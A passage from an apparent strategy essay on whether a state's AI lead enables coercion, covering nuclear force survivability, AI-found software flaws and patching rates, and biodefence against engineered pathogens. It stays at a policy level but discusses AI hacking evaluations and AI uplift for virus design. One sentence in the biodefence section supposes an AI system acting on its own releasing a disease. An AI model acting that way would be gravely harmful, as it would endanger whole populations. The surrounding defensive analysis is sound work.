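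That case supports Pimpale's claim that such windows can open. It also suggests that they may not be decisive, because the United States never used this one and the Soviet Union had other nuclear forces. Both points are reasons for a defending state to vary its forces and keep some of them out of reach at all times, because it may not learn of a breakthrough in time to react.

If AI systems improved from below human level to far above it within months, most of these times would mean little. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that this could change their conclusion. They still expect armed forces to need time for testing and new procedures, and leaders to hesitate before risking their country on a plan that nobody can fully rehearse.

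### Survivability and confidence

Hiding these forces well does not by itself keep leaders from acting on mistaken beliefs about them. A leading state that wrongly thinks it has found every submarine may attack and suffer the retaliation. A defending state that wrongly thinks its rival has found them may give in to threats it could have resisted, or adopt plans to launch at the first warning.

Horowitz writes that people often trust a new technology such as AI too much at first, a tendency called automation bias, and then too little after it disappoints them, until experience corrects their expectations. In experiments he describes, people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. An intelligence service that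 had just acquired a submarine-finding AI could make the same mistake, and the enemy would also be trying to deceive it.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know, with complete certainty, where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Most would probably hesitate, but a president may not need certainty to order a strike. Many scholars think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation" instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might consider a strike that fell well short of destroying the whole arsenal, especially if war already seemed inevitable.

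Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a defender is that its forces would survive, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI, such as automating early warning. He expects weaker nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He stresses that there is little evidence yet, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is so recent. If he is right, concealment and reliable communications not only help a state retaliate but also let a worried government wait. Launching on warning may save missiles from a first strike, but it leaves less time to decide, so a false alarm could start the war.

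Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments search their nuclear systems for flaws, especially in software, that advanced AI could exploit, and bring AI specialists into nuclear policy. Their reasoning is more convincing than Pimpale's for the next few years, because his argument depends on several projects succeeding at once before the defender responds. His argument is still a good reason to start these reviews early.

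### Countries without nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nuclear retaliation protects the rest only if a nuclear power would risk its own cities for them. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They expect a state with a large AI lead to win more wars of this kind, even if every nuclear arsenal remains secure. If the United States lost the AI race, they argue, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

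Allies with formal guarantees are better placed. An attack on one NATO member could bring in American, British and French nuclear forces, so a leading state might have to disarm three countries at once. But Pimpale thinks it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would honour their commitment even if China attacked the United States. A smaller ally could have even less confidence that they would retaliate on its behalf.

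The leading state may also use nuclear threats to deter other countries from helping its victim. Fakti's *Armageddon on Autopilot*, a reprint of an article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, describes their survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with a nuclear strike if they helped Estonia. Participants found the threat more believable, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. A system built to guarantee retaliation could therefore also help an aggressor isolate its victim.

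A country without nuclear weapons gains little directly from hidden submarines and hardened bunkers, since it has no nuclear forces to protect. Nuclear powers could threaten it before AI and can still do so, whether or not they are able to carry out a disarming strike. AI expands the range of easier, less drastic ways to pressure it, and even a firm ally is unlikely to threaten nuclear war in response to those. The country has to protect itself mainly by making its own networks, hospitals and supplies more resilient, with help from willing allies.

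## Cyber defence against a rival with better AI

A country that nuclear weapons do not protect has to defend its own networks, where a rival's lead in AI already matters. By 2026 the best AI models could find flaws in widely used software that human experts had missed for decades. Attackers can use these flaws to break into systems that the owners could otherwise repair, so much depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they act on what it finds.

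### What a cyber lead would gain

A leading state could use better hacking tools to suddenly cut off a rival's power, payments and telephones. The attack would force a concession only if many systems failed together and stayed down for long enough. It would also reveal the flaws it exploited, and once the victim had repaired them, the leader couldn't count on repeating it.

The leader might prefer to enter a network quietly and stay there so that it could do damage later. In February 2024, American security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese government had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The Chinese government denies this. Hidden access gives a state an option in a crisis, but it is awkward to use as a threat, because the proof needed to make the threat believable would help the victim find the access. A large AI lead would ease this problem,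 since a state that could easily get back in would lose little by revealing one way in.

Quick repairs and manual backups limit the damage from a sudden attack. They do less against an intruder with lasting access, because closing the hole the intruder came through doesn't remove them. The defender has to find the intruder, as Ukraine's defenders did in the country's power system in April 2022.

### How good the attackers' AI is

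The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through from first entry to final goal without help. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the American company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of them.

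The ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing a range is therefore better evidence of how a model would perform against a poorly watched network than against a well-guarded one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 4 to 7 months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as a February 2026 model on 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and about as well as a November 2025 model on the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and it doesn't claim that open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5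 made in April.

The gap in ability that a given lag produces depends on how fast models are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading model can handle tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long.

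Failed attacks are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the American models it compares. So good defences will probably reduce the damage more than the number of attempts, as with Mueller's cheap attacks.

### Finding the flaws

The defender's work starts with finding flaws before an attacker does. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real software, and the seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for them. The systems found 54 of the flaws (86 per cent, up from 37 per cent at the semi-final a year earlier) and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on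 average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Eight months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, describes a restricted release to defenders instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

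Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in impressive results, but independent reviewers checked some of them. The reviewers assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious, and judged 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be as serious as the model had estimated.

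OpenAI has restricted its strongest cyber models too. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Next Web. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety rules and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported.

### From a finding to a fix

Someone has to confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is, tell the people who maintain the software, and write a repair that breaks nothing else. Several counts measure how far this work lags behind discovery. Anthropic's May update tracks the serious flaws the company had reported to open-source maintainers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives totals from October, based on Anthropic's own scans and a survey of 33 organisations. VulnCheck, a security company, analyses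 Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later tally but is a weak source for it.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
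| October | Flaws found by surveyed partners and by Anthropic | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 | About 7% |
| 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | Open-source flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

These counts measure different things. The ledger includes many findings that Anthropic had not yet made public, and it omits some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. But in every count, far fewer flaws had been fixed than found. In May Anthropic could reasonably say that maintainers had not had time to respond. By the end of November the share fixed was no higher, although the later count also covers less serious flaws.

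A shortage of people explains much of the delay. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to repair, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They also have to deal with false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends its findings without human review. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

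Companies fix flaws faster when they repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws. This suggests that a defending state could gain more by paying people to maintain shared software than by buying a better tool for finding flaws.

The time available to fix flaws is also shrinking. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because different models increasingly find the same ones. VulnCheck's figures, which show 2 duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, are consistent with this. VulnCheck had warned that others would find and fix flaws that Anthropic left waiting.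 Anthropic allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, but attackers will not wait for the updates.

### Installing the fix

A patch protects a machine only once someone has installed it. Suppose a defender has a three-month head start, with a patch ready three months before an attacker can exploit the flaw. A fleet that halves its unpatched machines every month still has 12.5 per cent of them unpatched when the head start ends, while a fleet that takes six months to halve them has 71 per cent. In general, the unpatched share is 2^(−t/h), where t is the head start and h is the halving time.

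| Head start remaining when the fix is ready | Fleet that halves monthly | Fleet that halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5% unpatched | 71% unpatched |
| 2.5 months, after two weeks writing the fix | 18% | 75% |
| 1 month | 50% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The slow fleet would need 18 months to do as well as the fast one does in three months. Doubling the head start has the same effect in the formula as halving h, but the defender controls h, while the head start depends partly on how fast its rival improves.

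The same calculation can include discovery. Let d be the share of dangerous flaws that the defender finds and repairs before the attacker can use them. The average share of machines exposed to a dangerous flaw is then 1 − d × (1 − 2^(−t/h)). With a three-month head start, a slow fleet and d at 0.5, 85 per cent of machines are exposed. Finding every flaw would lower this to 71 per cent, while switching to the fast fleet with d still at 0.5 would lower it to 56 per cent.

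Faster installation therefore helps more than better discovery, provided the defender already finds a good share of the flaws. If it finds only one in ten, even the fast fleet leaves 91 per cent exposed, and better discovery helps more. Evidence from 2026 suggests that well-equipped defenders already find enough flaws for faster installation to help more, since they find them faster than anyone can fix them.

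Publishing a fix can also shorten the head start, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. If attackers take five days, the 2023 average that Raieste and colleagues cite, 89 per cent of machines in the fast fleet will still be unpatched, and 98 per cent in the slow one. Attackers ignore most flaws, though. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only 2 of the 442 flaws it had traced to Anthropic. This low rate is less reassuring when the attacker is a state that is saving its best methods for a crisis.

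The Glasswing counts support only part of the case for deployment. They confirm that discovery is no longer the slowest step, but they cover only fixes written, not fixes installed. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers in English hospitals in May 2017, is better evidence about installation. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months earlier, so faster discovery would not have helped the hospitals that had not installed it. One outbreak can't show how quickly a typical organisation updates its machines, so a government that wants to know will have to measure its own.

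If the fast fleet contains 10,000 machines, 1,250 are still unpatched after three months. Shutting down the whole organisation would be much harder than before, but a spy who wants lasting access may need only one unpatched machine.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders who repair flaws one at a time never finish, so they also need software that is written with fewer flaws. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors automatically, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists rebuilding old programs in these languages as a defensive use of the company's models.

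In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then use software to help prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. Testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. A proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, and it usually assumes that the hardware works as described. Formal verification has also been slow and expensive, so engineers have mostly used it for small, critical programs, but AI could make it much cheaper.

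In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin relies on these methods to argue that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. Once good tools for finding flaws and verifying code are openly available, developers can run them before releasing a program, so an attacker searches code that an equally capable tool has already searched. Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent flaw-finder would do well in the short term. He also expects some flaws to remain, because people struggle to state exactly what they want a program to do and will keep tolerating errors in software that doesn't matter much. He thinks neither exception should apply to systems that keep people alive.

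His evidence is thin. It includes a chart of falling error rates in the most carefully written software, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. His argument is still plausible, because developers can finish checking a program before release, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find. However, it concerns new code, and much of the software a rival would attack is already installed.

Old industrial equipment is the clearest difficulty. The controllers in a water plant or power station may run for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Operators are reluctant to update them because a faulty update could stop the plant, and a country can't replace them all quickly. Buterin's end state may therefore arrive for phones and web browsers many years before it arrives for water pumps, and a leading state that wanted to coerce a society would target the pumps.

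### Keeping critical functions out of reach

If the operator can't fix a controller, it can limit what an attacker could do with it. Steffenson manages research on sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson recommends a method that the laboratory has promoted for more than a decade. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, trace how the system delivers them, and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the worst failures. A turbine's mechanical governor is one such design.

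Steffenson doesn't propose disconnecting everything. Operators connected their equipment because remote control saves money, and they would lose those savings by disconnecting it. He argues that a one-time redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant monitoring rises, though he gives no figures. He also explains that companies put the work off because connection brings profits now, while resilience is almost impossible to value until an emergency. A government that wants isolation will therefore probably have to require it or help pay for it.

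When other cyber defences fail, some services can be run by hand. Water utility staff who can open valves manually can keep water flowing while engineers rebuild the computers, but only if enough of them have practised recently. A small utility might manage this way for weeks. Banks don't have enough clerks to process millions of card payments on paper, so they need separate backup systems and copies of their records that an intruder can't reach.

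If the attacker has a better model, isolation and manual fallback lose less of their effectiveness than searching for flaws does. They would also do the most to reduce the value of a sudden attack.

### If the leader keeps the best model

So far the companies with the strongest models have shared them with selected defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the three levels of access Anthropic introduced in October. The least restricted level is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and bank transfers, which Anthropic and the US government vet together. A foreign grid operator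 may therefore need Washington's approval to use the best tool for protecting its own grid, which would give Washington leverage.

Some commentators think the restrictions on Mythos already hurt defenders. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that attackers can now secretly run nearly equivalent open models, while most defenders cannot use Mythos. Anthropic replies that no company yet has safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict only while access is scarce. Giving more vetted defenders access would address much of Saxe's concern.

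A state can still mount some defence without the leader's best model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. Open models are especially useful to a state that distrusts the leader, because nobody can withdraw them after release, but they help attackers just as much. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after only two weeks of checks with vetted security partners.

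The patching formula shows how much such delays help defenders, assuming that fixes are ready at the start. After two weeks, 71 per cent of machines in even the fast fleet are still unpatched. After 4 months, the lower end of AISI's gap, 6 per cent of the fast fleet and 63 per cent of the slow fleet are unpatched. After 7 months, the upper end, the shares are 1 per cent and 45 per cent.

But if the leader keeps its model secret and uses it to attack, the defender has no head start. It can't repair a flaw that only the leader's model can find, and it may not learn for months that such a model exists. No one knows how many such flaws there are, and the number probably grows with the size of the lead.

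A leader that hoards software flaws also leaves itself exposed, because both sides run much of the same software. Suppose it finds a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and keeps it secret for use in an attack. Its own hospitals and banks then remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw, and the shorter disclosure periods suggest that others increasingly will. Telling the maintainers would get the flaw repaired, but the repair would protect its rival too. The leader could repair its own copies in secret, but doing this across thousands of private companies without the fix leaking would be hard. It therefore has some reason to share what its model finds, though less if its rival relies on different software.

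## Biodefence and the coercive value of engineered pathogens

A leading state that hoards software flaws leaves its own hospitals exposed, and releasing a contagious disease against a rival would put its own people at even greater risk. Travellers would carry the disease into neighbouring countries and probably back to the leading state. A threat to release it works only if the target believes that the state would accept that risk.

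### When a disease can serve as a threat

The target might believe a threat to release a contagious pathogen if the threatener could protect its own people, for instance with a vaccine that nobody else had. It might also believe the threat if the government making it didn't care how many of its own people died, or had a reputation for not caring. A closed dictatorship that was losing a war might already have that reputation, while an open trading country would struggle to acquire it. An AI system acting on its own would have no population to protect, so it would lack this reason not to release a disease.

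An AI lead matters most for protection. AI can help to engineer a pathogen by altering or designing its genes, but a country usually needs a vaccine as well to make a believable threat. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report says that in the past year a University of Cambridge team developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, including mutated strains. If only one country could design and make such vaccines quickly, it might be safe within weeks from a disease that others would fight for a year.

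A state that uses engineered pathogens for coercion also has to do so openly. As DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) point out in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a biological weapons programme can hide inside legitimate science, the weapons' effects may be delayed, and their source is often hard to trace. This appeals to secretive states that want to weaken a rival without admitting it, but a state that wants a concession gives up that cover and risks retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons or reliable allies are therefore the most likely targets of coercion.

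In the earlier worked example, q was the chance that coercion works and K was what the threatener loses by attempting it. With a contagious disease, K includes the deaths the threatener would suffer at home. Defences in the target country reduce q, and if they work better than the threatener's own, releasing the disease would mainly hurt the threatener and bystanders. But a well-defended country also meets the first condition for making such threats itself, and a nervous rival may notice this.

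### How much AI helps to make a pathogen

AI can already contribute to expert work on viruses. King and colleagues report in *Science* that they used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the designers were specialists.

The best evidence about amateurs comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

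Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the others succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

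The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models that were more than a year old by late 2026. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they didn't perform the tasks as one continuous process.

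The trial helps in judging how much a terrorist with a chatbot could do in 2025, but not how much a leading state could gain. A government can employ trained biologists, who know when a model's answer is wrong and what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other studies have found larger gains among experts. A government also has laboratories and years to work in, and the Soviet Union made biological weapons in large quantities long before these models existed.

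Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have distorted policy on unconventional weapons. The lack of any well-known case of a state winning a concession by threatening to release a disease supports their argument. But a state that wanted this option could probably develop it. NTI (2024), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects controls on materials and knowledge to struggle to stop wealthy states, so it recommends changing their incentives. Defences are one way to change those incentives.

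### What each defence contributes

The first task is to detect the disease. The PCR tests used in the COVID-19 pandemic detect only known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a hospital swab, and can detect an unfamiliar one. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means finding it when it is about a tenth of the size.

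Cleaning indoor air can protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. People don't have to change their behaviour, but a very large number of buildings need the equipment. Masks and other protective equipment are quicker to deploy if the government has already bought them. They matter especially for people who run water plants, power stations and food deliveries, because a threat of disease is much more frightening if it could stop these services too.

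Stockpiled medicines are available on the first day but treat only certain diseases, while new vaccines can match the actual germ but take time to develop. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, note that one COVID-19 vaccine candidate reached clinical trials in just over a month, and that discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. Military medical products have historically taken more than five years to develop and field, and may no longer match the threat when they arrive, according to *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions*, a US military page on DVIDS. Britain aims to be able to scale up new vaccines and treatments within 100 days.

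### How far these measures could cut transmission

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* gives the most optimistic estimate. It suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If each measure acts on whatever spread the others leave, together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5).

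A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks when the actual number, R, falls below 1. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring R to between 0.67 and 1. Buterin puts the combined effect at 10- to 20-fold, and at the lower end measles would still spread, with R between 1.2 and 1.8.

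His three factors are rough guesses, and he cites no studies for them. It is possible to work out what each would require:

- **Cleaner air.** In a room where the air mixes well, a fourfold cut requires removing germs four times as fast. But people also infect each other face to face, before the room's air can carry the germs to a filter. If a quarter of transmission happens this way, the overall cut is about 2.3-fold.
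- **Immediate warning.** A threefold cut means preventing two-thirds of the infections that people would otherwise pass on. Suppose that a test detects the infection when half of a person's transmission is still to come, and that isolation prevents 80 per cent of that half, because some people go to work and others infect their families. The cut is then about 1.7-fold.
- **Stronger immune defences.** A factor of 1.5 means preventing a third of infections. If the treatment prevents only a sixth, the factor is 1.2.

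Together these more cautious assumptions, which are also invented, give a cut of about 4.6-fold instead of 18-fold.

The measures also have to be in place where people infect each other. If a fraction c of transmission happens in such places, and the measures cut it 18-fold there, then

R = R0 × (1 − c + c/18)

If R0 is 6, covering half of transmission lowers R to about 3.2. Stopping the outbreak requires covering about 88 per cent. The table gives figures for other diseases and for the more cautious estimate.

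| R0 | R with half of transmission covered (18-fold cut) | Coverage needed to bring R to 1 (18-fold cut) | Coverage needed to bring R to 1 (4.6-fold cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 71% | 85% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 88% | Not possible |
| 12 | 6.3 | 97% | Not possible |
| 18 | 9.5 | 100% | Not possible |

Once measures greatly reduce transmission where they are used, their coverage matters more than the exact size of the reduction. With an R0 of 6, even measures that blocked all transmission where they were used would have to cover about 83 per cent of transmission to stop an outbreak growing. Much transmission happens at home, where governments rarely install anything, so covering only offices, schools and trains would probably not be enough. Treatments and tests that people carry with them also cover them at home, so coverage in a realistic programme would differ between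 measures.

Partial coverage still slows an outbreak. Suppose each round of infection takes five days and the outbreak starts with 100 people. With R at 6, it grows to a million new infections per round in about 26 days. This takes 40 days with R at 3.2 and 98 days with R at 1.6, which is almost as long as Britain's target time for a new vaccine. For a disease with an R0 of 6, reaching 1.6 requires covering about 78 per cent of transmission under the 18-fold assumption. The vaccine would then arrive before the worst of the epidemic, although making and injecting enough doses would take longer. A government that expects this has less reason to accept an ultimatum.

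### The case for deterrence by denial

Parthemore and Weber work at the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research organisation, and Weber used to run the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. They argue that the United States should make biological attacks so ineffective that no one bothers to develop biological weapons. The Council and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had already brought experts together in 2019 to discuss making these weapons obsolete.

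American forces have long trained to keep fighting after a biological attack. Parthemore and Weber also want to use preparedness to dissuade attackers. Their example is Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea held between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. They credit the collaboration with helping South Korea respond well to COVID-19. North Korea didn't attack, but, as with Finland's long peace, that doesn't show the preparations were the reason.

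The COVID-19 pandemic complicates Parthemore and Weber's case. The United States had many of the necessary tools, yet more than 650,000 Americans died in under two years. They blame political failures, and concede that the strategy will be credible only if Americans and their leaders unite against biological threats. Hostile governments also watched the response, and may have concluded that a frightened and divided public would press its leaders to give in.

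American officials adopted similar language in 2026. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) summarises a speech by Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence policy. Kadlec wanted adversaries to know that the United States can deny them the benefits of a biological attack, and said the aim was never to be vulnerable to "biological blackmail". This is the clearest official statement of the idea, but Kadlec also threatened punishment, promising that anyone who used such weapons would regret it. The speech accompanied *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (INSS, 2026), a National Defense University study sponsored by a Pentagon agency.

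DiEuliis and Giordano consider denial important but not enough by itself. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood Randall argues that both denial and punishment are increasingly insufficient, because AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving more people access to dangerous capabilities. Sherwood Randall proposes instead to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring them a strategic advantage. This is still deterrence by denial, but with more emphasis on recovery and on identifying the attacker.

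The disagreement about nuclear threats is sharper. Parthemore and Weber want the United States to stop using them to deter biological attacks, because they are risky and less likely to work than denial. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* adds that extending nuclear deterrence to biological threats could weaken the taboo against nuclear use, and that a society can reduce the harm from a disease in ways it can't for a nuclear explosion. A nuclear power's threat to retaliate still seems useful against open coercion, because the coercer has identified itself. But after a secret release, the victim may never be sure whom to punish, so it has to rely mostly on denial.

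### Programmes and funding in 2026

The UK government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, of which £1 billion is for Weybridge, £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down and £250 million for Harwell. A new pandemic strategy comes with around £1 billion for health protection. Fourteen departments and agencies use a "Biothreats Radar", which combines government data with public sources and proved useful during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Officials tested their plans in Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people and which ministers describe as the country's largest ever non-military exercise. Moderna has opened a plant at Harwell to make mRNA vaccines, which proved quick to design during the Covid-19 pandemic.

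The Council on Strategic Risks has described the British strategy as implicitly one of deterrence by denial, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Even Al Mauroni, who is sceptical of nightmare scenarios, has praised the strategy. But the government's list of its main achievements over the year consists largely of surveillance, laboratories, vaccines and exercises. It doesn't include a programme to clean the air in ordinary buildings, the measure that matters most to Buterin's estimate.

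The United States has moved less steadily. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people worked on biological security at the White House. ChinaTechNews' *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of a newspaper report, says that staff cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted this expertise and that the White House is now trying to strengthen its safeguards. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the capacity and update the national strategies.

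The military has been more active. *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Army aims to be able to fight and win amid biological attacks by 2035. *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026) reports further details that officials gave in October. *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026) mentions a new agreement between the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health to develop treatments, tests and protective equipment. Mauroni also complains that officials and think tanks exaggerate biological dangers and promote new ideas that change little.

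An army that can fight through an epidemic denies an attacker a military advantage, but it protects much less against coercion, because the threat would be directed at civilians. If soldiers have masks and vaccines and civilians do not, the government may still have to choose between giving in to the attacker's demands and risking an epidemic in its cities.

### A disease that does not spread

Anthrax kills many of those it infects but doesn't pass from person to person. This makes it a more usable threat than a contagious pathogen, because it won't spread back to the threatener's own population, and the threatener needs neither a national vaccination campaign nor a reputation for cruelty. Since R is already close to zero, measures that reduce transmission, such as isolating patients, achieve nothing, and a warning that someone is infected helps only by getting that person treated.

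The defence therefore depends on limiting exposure and treating people quickly. Parthemore and Weber warn that a large attack could kill millions, and recommend putting protective equipment and antibiotics in place beforehand, rehearsing plans to distribute them, and vaccinating widely. Filters would help people indoors. Distributing antibiotics is harder than stockpiling them, and a city that has enough is still poorly protected if it needs two weeks to hand them out.

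Denial works less well against a non-contagious pathogen than against a contagious one, because some people would fall ill before anyone noticed the attack. But a non-contagious pathogen lacks the main attraction of a contagious one, which is that a single release could reach a whole country. The attacker would have to strike again for each new area, and each attack would give the victim more evidence and more reason to retaliate. Such a threat resembles a threat of bombing, and a government would probably respond to it in much the same way.

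### A leader that vaccinates in secret

A leading state could try to protect itself by vaccinating its population before making any threat. If the pathogen had an R0 of 6, at least 83 per cent of people would have to be immune for the disease to die out at home. If the vaccine protected nine in ten recipients, 93 per cent of the population would need it, or about 315 million people in a country of 340 million.

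A government might disguise some of a mass vaccination as a routine campaign, but factory workers, doctors and customs officers would all handle the vaccine. Foreign hospitals might find unexplained antibodies in travellers' blood. Vaccinating only officials and soldiers would be much easier to hide, but the state would have to convince its target that it was willing to lose the rest of its own population.

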